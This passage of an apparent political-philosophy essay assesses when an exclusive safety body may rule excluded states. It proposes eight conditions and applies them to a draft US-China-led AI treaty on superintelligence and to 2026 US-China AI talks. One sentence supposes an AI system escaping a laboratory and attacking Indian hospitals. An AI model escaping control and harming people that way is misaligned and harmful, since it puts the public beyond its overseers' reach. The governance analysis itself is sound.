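The Antarctic Treaty and the smallpox arrangement are also partial exceptions to the pattern. The United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the treaty at the height of the Cold War, and both kept smallpox stocks. Neither could easily have shut the other out of Antarctica or persuaded it to give up the virus. A body that controls a dangerous technology probably has more need to include its members' rivals than a trade organisation does, since a rival left outside may build the technology in secret.

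### What the cases can tell a body facing catastrophe

Three cases cannot show how often exclusive bodies open up or become safer. All three have lasted for decades, which is partly why people study them. If other bodies collapsed because outsiders refused to cooperate, looking only at the survivors would make exclusion seem more workable than it is.

Outsiders would also give up far more under the council's ban than they did in the Antarctic and smallpox cases. Countries without Antarctic stations gave up little they could have used, and few governments wanted smallpox virus. Unlike the climate clubs that Huseby and colleagues defended, the council would not let outsiders join. Long acceptance of the Antarctic Treaty is therefore weak evidence that states would accept the council.

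Smallpox is the closest case because a mistake could kill people everywhere. It is good evidence against the claim that those who hold a dangerous technology must exclude everyone else from decisions about it. For more than 25 years, experts from every region have supervised research on the virus, and governments that don't hold it have debated its future, all without being given samples. But the smallpox system has never had to stop an attack within hours, and it has never made either of the two countries that hold the virus give it up.

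The Basel Committee's members widened it after a financial crisis had discredited them, and the world could recover from that crisis. If a council waited for a similar failure before admitting new members, there might be no survivors to admit. Slow reform could also make a catastrophe more likely. If a mistake in the council's safety rules kept the annual risk at 0.4% instead of 0.3% for 28 years, as long as Malaysia took to join the Antarctic Treaty, the chance of a catastrophe in that time would rise from about 8% to about 11%. The council would need to open its rules to challenge after near misses, while there was still time to correct them.

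## What minimum conditions would an exclusive safety body have to meet?

The council of eight could promise to open its safety rules to challenge after every near miss, but the 185 excluded states could not enforce that promise. To have the right to rule them, the council has to give them a firmer guarantee. Some international bodies already follow procedures that protect outsiders who have no vote.

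### Global administrative law

When a government agency closes a factory, the owner can usually ask for a hearing, written reasons and review by an independent judge. These protections come from administrative law, which controls officials without putting every decision to a vote. Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) argue in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* that a similar body of law is developing around international institutions, many of which now regulate much as national agencies do. They define global administrative law as the rules and practices that affect these institutions' accountability, especially through transparency, participation, reasoned decisions, legality and effective review.

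One of their main examples is a trade dispute over shrimp. The United States had restricted imports from countries that did not do enough to protect sea turtles from fishing nets. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body found that the United States had given the exporting countries no "formal opportunity to be heard" and required it to provide one, though those countries still had no vote on American law. The Financial Action Task Force likewise lets non-members comment before it puts them on a list of uncooperative countries.

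Kingsbury and colleagues think nobody has yet produced a convincing theory of global democracy, so they suggest that global administrative law might focus for now on more modest aims, such as protecting the rights of individuals and states. This approach suits the council because the 185 could have a right to a hearing even if there is no world parliament.

Critics might object that fair procedures make an unjust institution look respectable without changing who controls it. Kingsbury and colleagues take this objection seriously, and add that most current proposals would make global bodies more accountable to rich countries. The objection would be justified if hearings never changed the council's decisions. The 185 excluded states therefore need some power that the eight members cannot ignore, as well as a hearing.

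### Accountability before and after preventive force

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane (2004) designed a way to hold even very powerful states to account. They define preventive force as military action against a harm that is neither happening nor imminent. The council similarly restricts other states because of a harm that may be decades away.

Under their proposal, a state that wanted to use preventive force would have to:

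- sign a contract with a diverse group of states;
- present its evidence to the Security Council;
- agree in advance to let an impartial body judge its action afterwards.

The judges would examine whether the state had told the truth and acted proportionately, and the state would face sanctions if they found against it. States that had opposed the action would also have to answer for what they had said. If the Security Council blocked the action, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies that used similar procedures.

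A powerful state might promise to pay compensation and then refuse. Buchanan and Keohane suggest making it deposit assets beforehand, as in the agreements that ended the hostage crisis between the United States and Iran in 1981. A permanent member of the Security Council might also veto a report against itself. The Council could prevent this by deciding in advance to treat votes on the report and its penalties as procedural, because the veto does not apply to procedural votes.

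*Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) disputes the proposal's claim that preventive war can sometimes be justified. Buchanan and Keohane themselves came to doubt that a democratic coalition should authorise force. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, they look more favourably on letting a state choose in advance which others may intervene in its territory and in what circumstances, such as a violent attempt to overthrow its democracy. But the deposits and the later judgment could be useful to the 185 even if preventive war is always wrong.

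### The eight conditions

The table lists what the council would have to do and where each condition comes from. "Inferred" means the condition follows from the arguments about the council rather than from an existing rule or proposal.

| Condition | What the council would have to do | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Exclude states only where this lowers the risk, and no further than necessary | Inferred, with a parallel in trade law |
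| Benefit | Leave excluded states better off than under the best feasible alternative | The 2006 criterion of comparative benefit; its focus on excluded states is inferred |
| Proportionality | Keep measures against outsiders proportionate and respect basic rights | Global administrative law and the 2006 criteria |
| Reasons | Publish reasons, and show secret evidence to inspectors whom excluded states trust | Global administrative law; the inspectors are inferred |
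| Hearing | Hear excluded states before deciding, and answer their arguments | Global administrative law |
| Review | Accept independent reviewers who can impose a cost | Global administrative law and the 2004 proposal |
| Admission | Publish criteria for joining, and not let members alone apply them | Inferred from how existing clubs choose members |
| Expiry | Give up its powers unless excluded states agree to renew them | Mostly inferred, with a parallel in theories of state consent |

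### Necessity, benefit and proportionality

Trade law lets a country restrict imports for purposes such as safety, but no more than is reasonably necessary. The necessity condition applies the same idea to membership, so the council would have to explain why sharing each of its powers would be dangerous. The risk of leaks could justify keeping designs from the 185, but not denying them a vote on how much risk to accept.

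The eight could widen participation in stages. They might object that nobody can know whether a wider body would be safe without trying it, and that trying it could be fatal, but the 185 could start by voting on low-risk medical uses, where mistakes would be easy to correct. If independent reviewers found no increase in near misses, the council could share more important decisions with the 185.

The benefit condition stops the eight from using gains for their own people to excuse losses elsewhere. It is hard to apply because honest experts can disagree by a factor of ten about the council's results. The eight can reduce the doubt about whether they meet it by sharing what the technology produces. They can do this without sharing the technology itself, since a hospital can use a medicine without having the design of the laboratory that makes it. If the ban deprived the 185 of a treatment that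 would save 100,000 lives a year, the eight could supply it at cost. Any country that still lost on balance would have a claim to compensation.

Courts already test for proportionality. The European Court of Human Rights asks whether a restriction on a right is proportionate to its purpose, and a German court criticised an international sports federation for punishing an athlete too harshly for doping. By the same standard, the council should direct its penalties at a forbidden laboratory without restricting the country's food and medicine.

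Almost any penalty can seem proportionate when half of humanity might die. Cutting the annual risk by 0.01 percentage points would save 400,000 expected lives a year, so a simple count could favour a blockade that killed 50,000 people. The condition therefore also protects basic rights, whatever the estimated benefit. The deaths would be certain, but the number of lives saved would be an estimate made by the states imposing the blockade.

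### Secrecy and the evidence

The council would need to keep some secrets. Buchanan and Keohane accept that even the Security Council may be effective only because its most important negotiations are private.

Keohane (2007), in *Governance and Legitimacy*, still wants openness to be the default, because public discussion can correct the problems that too much openness causes, but the public cannot respond to what officials do in secret. On this view, the eight could negotiate in private and keep designs secret, but would have to publish the reasons for their decisions. For example, they could say they stopped a shipment because it contained a restricted component, without explaining how the component worked.

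The 185 could choose scientists to inspect the secret evidence and report whether it supported the council's published reasons. The eight could reject a candidate for a stated security reason, but the 185 would choose the replacement.

Each inspector might leak a secret or attract spies, but the additional risk need not be large. If 3,000 people in the eight states already had access to the designs, adding 12 inspectors would increase the number of people with access by 0.4%. The council could also keep the files in one guarded building and show no inspector a complete design. If the eight states considered even this too dangerous, they would have to explain why they trusted 3,000 of their own citizens but no scientist from any other country.

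### Speed and the right to a hearing

Giving outsiders a hearing can improve a decision as well as show them respect. When the Basel Committee was revising its rules on bank capital, it published drafts, invited comments and gave reasons for its changes. The council could do the same when setting safety limits. It would have to answer the main arguments, even those it rejected, so that outsiders could see whether it had understood them.

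When a warning could let a government move equipment before inspectors arrive, the council should act first and hold the hearing afterwards. Keohane and Buchanan made a similar allowance in their proposal for regulating drone strikes. According to Just Security, they accept that states often cannot get authorisation beforehand, but would require them to publish a plausible rationale within two weeks and submit to an independent investigation.

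Few of the council's decisions would need such speed. It could take months to set a limit on its members' experiments, because discussing the limit would not help anyone hide a laboratory. Kingsbury and colleagues say the need for speed and confidentiality might justify lighter procedures for international decisions. But they also see a case for stricter ones, since international decisions are less visible than national ones and no parliament supervises them.

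### Reviewers who can impose a cost

The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people affected by Bank-funded projects. It can report that the Bank has broken its own policies, but it cannot stop or change a project. If the council's reviewers had only this power, the eight could ignore an unfavourable report.

Deposits would give the reviewers more influence. If each of the eight members deposited $5 billion, the reviewers could draw on $40 billion to compensate people the council had harmed. They could also suspend a member's licence if its laboratory broke the safety rules.

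Reviewers make mistakes too, and a mistaken ruling could make a catastrophe more likely. The council could limit this danger by letting reviewers take away its members' money and licences but not weaken its inspections or legalise dangerous experiments. A wrong decision would then cost the members money or delay their research without making the world less safe.

National courts could give the eight states another reason to accept good reviewers. When two workers tried to sue the European Space Agency in German courts, the European Court of Human Rights accepted the agency's immunity there partly because the workers had other ways to protect their rights. Bosnia's Constitutional Court went further in 2000, deciding that it could review some decisions of the international High Representative even though the country's peace agreement called him the final arbiter. Judges in the eight states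 might similarly refuse to leave disputes to the council unless it offered a fair review of its own.

### Admission

Davis found that existing clubs tend to admit their friends, so the council would need a public admission standard that members could not apply alone. The eight members and the 185 non-members could each appoint half of an admissions panel, and the two halves could agree on an independent chair to break ties. Applicants would receive written reasons and could appeal to the reviewers.

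Publishing a standard would not be enough if only rich countries could meet it. The Antarctic Treaty has this weakness because many countries cannot afford a polar station. The council could avoid this problem by separating the right to vote from permission to hold the technology. A country without a laboratory could then help set the safety limits.

This separation would also help with an applicant that the eight did not trust. They might fear that a new government would misuse the technology, even if the country's laboratories were safe today. The council could let the country vote without showing it any designs. It could also withdraw a licence when a government became dangerous, as long as the same rule applied to the eight.

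### Expiry and obstruction

Buchanan and Keohane describe a version of the consent standard in which states periodically reaffirm their consent, because they have an interest in checking whether an institution does its job. Even if consent alone does not make an institution legitimate, periodic renewal can be a useful safeguard, especially for outsiders who did not consent at the start.

Renewing the council could require the support of most of the 185 states, and those supporters would also have to contain most of the 185 states' combined population. No single dictator could then block renewal, and a large group of very small countries could not approve it alone. The vote would give the 185 states some of the control that republican theorists think people need in order to avoid domination.

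The danger is that the 185 might refuse to renew the council's powers until the eight gave them something unrelated, such as cheaper loans. If the risk returned to 0.5% a year during a six-month dispute, the delay would cause 4 million additional expected deaths.

The political scientist Inis Claude compared the Security Council's veto to a fuse in an electrical circuit, because it stops the Council from acting when the great powers are in sharp conflict. This makes sense when acting could start a major war. But for the council of eight, doing nothing could also be fatal.

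The solution is for the members' own licences to lapse at once if the 185 refuse renewal, while the ban and the inspections continue for another year. With no licensed experiments, the risk would probably fall below 0.3%, so the 185 could not threaten the world by withholding their votes. The eight would want their licences back, and the 185 would want the medicines and inspections to continue, so both sides would have a reason to compromise. If they still disagreed after a year, the council would lose any claim to be obeyed, although anyone could still be justified in stopping a laboratory that was about to cause a disaster.

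*The Preventive Use of Force* would also hold opponents of an action accountable for false claims. In a safety body, this could discourage a government from hiding a laboratory while claiming that inspections were unnecessary. But the penalty should be for deception, not for voting against renewal, because a poor country that could be fined for voting no would not be able to vote freely.

### What an emergency could suspend

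An emergency could delay some of the conditions, but not cancel them:

- **Hearings and published reasons:** up to two weeks after an urgent measure. Designs could stay secret for as long as they remained dangerous.
- **Inspectors and reviewers:** up to three months after the council began work, while the 185 chose them. The council would have to preserve all its records from the first day.
- **Admission:** up to one year, to agree on a safety standard and appoint the panel.
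- **The first renewal vote:** up to two years after the council began work, with no extension.

The two-week limit follows the drone proposal. The other limits are rough estimates of how long governments would need to set up the arrangements, and different figures could be reasonable. If the council's own estimates were right, it would save 16 million expected lives over two years compared with having no institution, which is a strong reason to let it start before everything is ready.

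The necessity, benefit and proportionality conditions would apply in any emergency. The eight justify emergency powers by claiming that excluding others will protect everyone. If exclusion did not lower the risk, or the 185 did not benefit, the emergency would give the eight no reason to exclude them. Basic rights need the most protection in an emergency, because frightened governments are more likely to violate them.

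The eight might try to restart these periods by declaring a new emergency every two years. To prevent this, only the independent reviewers should be able to allow another suspension, for one specific danger and for no more than a few weeks. The 185 could also agree beforehand on what the council may do if, say, someone steals a design. The eight could then act immediately with authority the 185 had already given them. This would extend Buchanan and Keohane's idea of consent given in advance.

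### Which conditions matter most

Keohane treats two of his criteria, comparative benefit and minimal moral acceptability, as indispensable, but he thinks the others are more a matter of degree, since all institutions fail them to some extent. For the council, the benefit condition and the protection of basic rights therefore matter most. The necessity condition is equally important, because needless exclusion wrongs the 185 without making anyone safer.

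Independent review and access to the evidence come next, higher than Keohane's ranking might suggest, because the council claims to prevent something that has never happened. Without outside checks, the 185 could not know whether the council met any of the most important conditions.

The expiry clause ranks next because the 185 could refuse renewal until the council held proper hearings or published fair criteria for admission. Hearings and admission therefore rank lowest of the eight conditions, and the council could meet them imperfectly for a time without losing its whole claim to authority. A republican such as Pettit would probably rank expiry much higher, since it gives the 185 more control over the council than any other condition.

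### Two versions of the council

Suppose two possible councils would each cut the annual risk from 0.5% to 0.3%. The closed council has the permanent list of members described at the start, while the accountable council meets all eight conditions.

| Condition | Closed council | Accountable council |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Excludes the 185 from everything | Keeps designs secret but shares decisions about risk |
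| Benefit | Keeps the medicine and cheap power for its members | Supplies medicine at cost and compensates countries that lose |
| Proportionality | Can cut off all trade | Targets laboratories and exempts food and medicine |
| Reasons | Announces its decisions | Publishes reasons that trusted inspectors have checked |
| Hearing | Hears outsiders when it wants to | Answers them before deciding, or within two weeks in an emergency |
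| Review | Investigates itself | Lets reviewers spend deposits and suspend licences |
| Admission | Admits nobody | Admits states that meet a published standard |
| Expiry | Keeps its powers permanently | Needs the agreement of the 185 after two years |

The closed council could still deserve cooperation if the only alternative were no council, but it would have no right to be obeyed. The accountable council would have a good claim to cooperation in its first two years, and a much stronger claim to obedience if the 185 then voted to renew its powers. Both councils reduce the risk by the same amount, so their authority differs because of how they share the benefits and who can control them.

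The choice is harder if accountability makes the council less effective. Suppose hearings and reviews slowed it down, so that it reduced the annual risk only to 0.31% instead of 0.3%. The extra 0.01 percentage points would mean 400,000 more expected deaths a year. But the closed council might be making a mistake that kept the real risk at 0.4%. If independent reviewers would always catch such a mistake, the accountable council would be safer whenever the closed council had more than a 10% chance of making it.

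The accountable council would no longer meet the strict definition of an exclusive body once the 185 could vote on renewal and on acceptable risk, because they would then share in its main decisions. The eight could still run the laboratories and guard the designs. A council could therefore begin as an exclusive body and meet these conditions, but it could not remain fully exclusive for long.

The eight would give up profits and power by accepting this, but they might gain help in return. Buchanan and Keohane point out that other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 without authorisation, and when they were writing it was paying more than 80% of the cost itself. This is only weak evidence that authorisation brings in money, because the two wars differed in many other ways. But the council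 also needs customs officers and inspectors to have access across 185 countries, which would be very expensive for the eight to obtain by force.

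## How do current proposals for governing advanced AI treat the states they leave out?

No government has founded a council like the imaginary one, but researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, have drafted an AI treaty that gives two states a similar position. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the full text and a commentary. Artificial superintelligence means AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The researchers think building it with current methods could cause human extinction, and that even a 10% chance of this would justify stopping until it can be done safely, possibly for decades. They offer the treaty text as an illustration and describe its numbers as best guesses.

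### What the draft treaty would forbid

The limits depend on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations is forbidden. For training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴, a country must report it in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the site. Anyone may freely train a model with fewer than 10²² operations.

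Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one. Larger groups of chips would have to be in monitored facilities. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used about three times the upper limit to train its V3 model, so the treaty would ban some training that companies were already doing in 2025. It would also restrict research into better training methods. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

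The limits also apply to the United States and China, whereas the council of eight keeps a technology it forbids to others. Scher and colleagues accept that the United States would give up its lead. The treaty would still preserve some inequality. Companies that had already trained models above the limit could keep offering them, but a country without such a model could not train one. Openly released models would narrow this gap, since anyone with enough chips can run them.

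### A council of two

The treaty aims for worldwide membership, but it is governed by an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council sets policy and the budget, approves special inspections and appoints the head of the technical body. It decides by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The Council may invite other treaty members to join its discussions without a vote. The other 191 members of the United Nations could therefore join the treaty without gaining a vote on the main decisions, which makes this an exclusive body in the strict sense.

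Scher and colleagues argue that the Council should reflect where power over AI lies. Most frontier development happens in the United States and China, so no agreement can work without them. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped but did not enforce the limits elsewhere, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They also say the agreement's flexibility is "maximized by limiting the number of parties required to modify it".

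The Council could add members, and Scher and colleagues expect that these might include states with great power or particular leverage over AI, but the text contains no criteria for a seat. The Netherlands might get one because a Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Kenya has no such leverage to help it get a seat, even though a catastrophe would also kill people there.

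### What happens to states that refuse

Countries outside the treaty would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. They would also need the technical body's authorisation to buy other advanced chips, a category the treaty defines broadly enough to include many chips in phones and hospital equipment. Scher and colleagues treat access to chips as a reason to join, and suggest that members could also stop outsiders from renting AI chips over the internet.

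If a country broke the limits anyway, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. These penalties make the treaty binding on outsiders in practice. The treaty presumes that any unauthorised training above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, even if the country has another purpose, such as improving a translation system.

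In their draft treaty, Scher and colleagues base the use of force on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter. Many international lawyers deny that this right covers a threat that is not yet imminent, and a treaty cannot remove a non-member's legal protection against attack. The draft does require that any force members use be necessary and proportionate and stop once the danger has passed. It forbids them from using force to take territory or change a government. The attacker must also publish its reasons as soon as security allows.

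### Changing the rules, settling disputes and leaving

The Council can amend the treaty without the agreement of any other member. It must send them its proposals and reasons and let them suggest changes, but it can ignore their suggestions. The commentary refers to "substantial support from the parties" for major revisions, but the article requires only consensus on the Council. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Scher and colleagues often use as a model, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it.

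A member may leave if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give a year's notice. During that year it must hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its equipment for making such chips. After leaving, it can still face military action if it appears to be building superintelligence.

Suppose Brazil joined, and the United States and China later banned a type of medical AI that Brazilian hospitals used. Brazil could object but not block the change, and it could leave only by giving up its AI hardware. Its original consent would do little to justify the ban, because it would have agreed to whatever rules two other countries chose later. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for making withdrawal difficult, since a country could otherwise join, build up a chip industry and then leave. But when leaving is this hard, members need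 more control over the rules.

A member accused of a breach must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and reply within five days. If this does not settle the matter, the Council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each apparently block a finding against itself, even one that it had bombed another country without good reason. Each could also block a special inspection of its own sites.

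The treaties that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents give other states more power than their own proposal does. They compare their Council to the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has 35 members. Their inspections follow those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it, so no country can block an inspection of itself with only its own vote.

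### The draft treaty and the eight conditions

The treaty meets none of the minimum conditions completely, though it comes closer than the closed council of eight.

| Condition | Met? | What the draft provides |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Partly | Good reasons to control chips, weaker ones to deny other members a vote |
| Benefit | Uncertain | A lower risk for everyone if it works, but no compensation for countries that lose |
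| Proportionality | Partly | Limits on force, but very broad restrictions on chip sales |
| Reasons | Partly | Public reasons for military action, but full evidence only for two states |
| Hearing | Partly | Members can reply to complaints and attend reviews every three years; outsiders have no such rights |
| Review | No | The Council judges its own members |
| Admission | No, for the Council | No published standard for a seat |
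| Expiry | No | Unlimited duration and no renewal vote |

The treaty lets the head of the technical body tighten a limit immediately when waiting would be dangerous, and the change lasts 30 days before the Council has to approve it. This weakens the main argument for denying other members a vote, which is that a small Council can act quickly. If 30 days were too short to consult more countries, the treaty could allow 90. The Council's small size would then save time only on decisions that can wait.

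The treaty's benefit depends on estimates that nobody can check against experience. Every country would gain if the treaty prevented extinction, but if superintelligence turned out to be safe or impossible, countries with many untreated diseases might lose the most from slower progress. The exceptions for medical AI would reduce that loss, but the technical body decides on them and either Council member can veto them. The treaty does not entitle poor countries to any share of the AI services that remain legal.

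Restricting ordinary advanced chips is harder to defend than restricting AI chips. It could stop a hospital from replacing a scanner, a harm that has little to do with superintelligence. Scher and colleagues also propose that members minimise harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which protects civilians less than the condition requires.

Access to evidence is even more unequal than voting. The technical body must give the United States and China everything it learns, unfiltered. Other members may receive summaries of tests, and the public may receive details if the body's head thinks releasing them could reduce the risk of extinction. A country facing an attack would therefore have no right to have the evidence against it examined by scientists it trusts.

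A few changes would repair most of these faults:

- A Council member could not vote on a complaint about its own conduct.
- Independent reviewers would judge every military action and could award compensation from money the two powers had deposited.
- Amendments would need the support of most other members as well as the Council.
- The other members would vote after two years on whether to renew the Council's powers.

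None of these changes would stop inspectors from shutting down an illegal data centre. The United States and China might still reject them, since powerful states rarely agree to let others judge their use of force. The Council's defenders could then argue that a flawed treaty is better than none. That would give other countries a reason to cooperate for a time, but they would have no duty to obey every rule the two powers made.

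### Proposals that give other states more say

The most direct contrast to the draft is a plan centred on the United Nations, set out in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025). Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the group behind it for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in China. They argue that no single country or region can control risks that cross borders, and they want all countries to be represented and to have equal opportunities to develop and use AI. The two proposals disagree about chips in particular. Scher and colleagues expect that denying countries chips will bring them into the treaty, while Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh think export controls have failed to stop AI from spreading and that such measures make countries less willing to cooperate.

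Each side could be right about different countries. A state that only wants to use AI might join to keep its supply of chips, while one that fears dependence might start making its own. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's view suits China, the main target of American chip controls, and many of their contributors work for Chinese companies or state bodies. This does not refute their argument, but it gives countries other than the United States and China reason to look for independent evidence.

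Earlier proposals usually divided the work among several institutions. According to Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Lewis Ho and colleagues suggested four bodies in 2023: one to establish the science, one to set standards, one to widen access to advanced AI, and one to reduce its risks through safety research. Another review from that year counted 47 proposals for international AI institutions. Ho and colleagues' plan is now mainly of historical interest, but separating these functions is still useful because states that agree to let a few laboratories do dangerous safety research need not let those laboratories set the standards or decide who gets access.

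In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2022), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that people often define good AI governance by its outcomes, such as avoiding harm, and so overlook how decisions are made. They hold that political legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and conclude that much existing global AI governance falls short of it.

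Their argument counts heavily against a two-member council in which one member is not a democracy. It does not require a global vote on every inspection, since Erman lets the requirements of legitimacy vary with an institution's function. Defenders of the draft could reply that no global democracy exists to decide how much AI the world may build. But this is also a reason to give democratic governments a larger part in the decision, since they can represent at least some of the people affected.

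### Who takes part now

In September 2024 the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reported how many countries had taken part in seven initiatives outside the UN. These included the AI principles of the OECD and the G20, and the declaration from the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. Of the UN's 193 members, 118 had taken part in none, and only seven countries had taken part in all seven.

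By this count, about 61% of states were absent from the main agreements made outside the UN. Natorski likewise finds that only a few states take part continuously in the most important AI initiatives. The count is a weaker measure of states' influence, because a country can sign a declaration that others wrote. Some of the initiatives also belonged to groups with fixed membership, so absence was not always a government's choice.

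The UN has since opened two channels for wider participation, both limited to non-military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly set the terms for a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and assess research on AI's risks and benefits, but they cannot tell governments what to do. The Dialogue lets all member states discuss policy, and the Assembly scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

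The panel and the Dialogue do well on participation, but they cannot inspect a data centre or stop a dangerous experiment. They could still help states outside a council of two. The panel could check claims about the danger, and governments could use the Dialogue to question a draft treaty before it became final, though neither body would give these states a vote on it.

In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the European Union called for stronger control of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The appeal shows that demands for control do not come only from the two leading powers, the United States and China. But it gives the signatories no say in what those two countries agree between themselves.

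### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China are much closer to having a channel for serious AI incidents than to signing a treaty. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up such a channel and to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the talks would take place by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* adds that China announced the same arrangements as part of an eight-point consensus.

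The channel that the United States and China agreed to set up for AI incidents had no start date. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) pointed out that it was also unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what information each side would share. If an AI system escaped from a laboratory and attacked Indian hospitals, India would have no assurance that either government would pass on a warning.

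President Donald Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general version from the Chinese news agency Xinhua, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI "under human control".

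These accounts are compatible, but they could describe different promises. Bessent's version seems to forbid an AI system from launching a major military operation by itself. Xi's words could mean only that people should supervise the technology in general. Without an agreed text, other states cannot tell which promise the two leaders made or whether either has broken it.

Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), nobody explained what these would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply. The leaders were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A treaty on the scale of the draft still looked distant, since Trump had said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

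So far the two governments have promised only to talk and to restrain themselves, which requires nobody's permission. Scher and colleagues' plan starts in much the same way. In their hypothetical path to a treaty, the two powers first make a joint declaration, then open secure channels and test ways of checking each other. Other countries adopt the resulting system later. By then the two powers may have settled most of the terms, so other countries would need to take part before the treaty's final stage.

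### India, Southeast Asia and the case for starting with two

India has long opposed the model on which the draft AI treaty is based. It never joined the NPT, which recognises five nuclear powers and forbids nuclear weapons to everyone else. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister, called this division "nuclear apartheid". India objected to the treaty but still built the weapons it was meant to contain, and had tested them that May. The draft AI treaty is fairer than the NPT in that its training limits apply to the great powers. But it also gives those powers the only two votes, which India could reasonably question.

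Access to AI matters to India as much as votes. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi said governance was also about ensuring access for all, especially in poorer countries, which have the least computing power and money. A treaty that prevented a catastrophe but left India dependent on American and Chinese models would meet only part of that demand.

Southeast Asian countries have similar reasons for concern. AsiaOne reports that in November 2026 the American government tightened its controls on chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies can rent. Malaysia and its neighbours host many such centres. According to KJZZ, Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. Both decisions could reduce investment in the region without its governments being heard.

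Southeast Asian governments have also tried for decades to avoid choosing between Washington and Beijing. While the two compete, a small country can sometimes turn to one when the other makes unreasonable demands. If they jointly controlled the supply of AI chips, it would lose that option. Small states could then have less protection against both powers, even if the cooperation made the world safer.

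The best argument for starting with two countries is that delay may make any treaty impossible to enforce. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If this continued, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need less than 10²² after a little over four years. Anyone could then train it while staying below the level at which monitoring begins. Negotiations among 193 countries could easily take that long.

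This is a strong reason for the United States and China to stop their most dangerous training without waiting for everyone else. They could also share what they learn about inspections, and invite India, Southeast Asian states and others to help write the rules that would apply outside their borders. They would also need those countries' help to enforce a wider ban. Taiwan's leading company makes about 90% of the most advanced AI processors, and the customs officers who might spot smuggled chips work in ports around the world.
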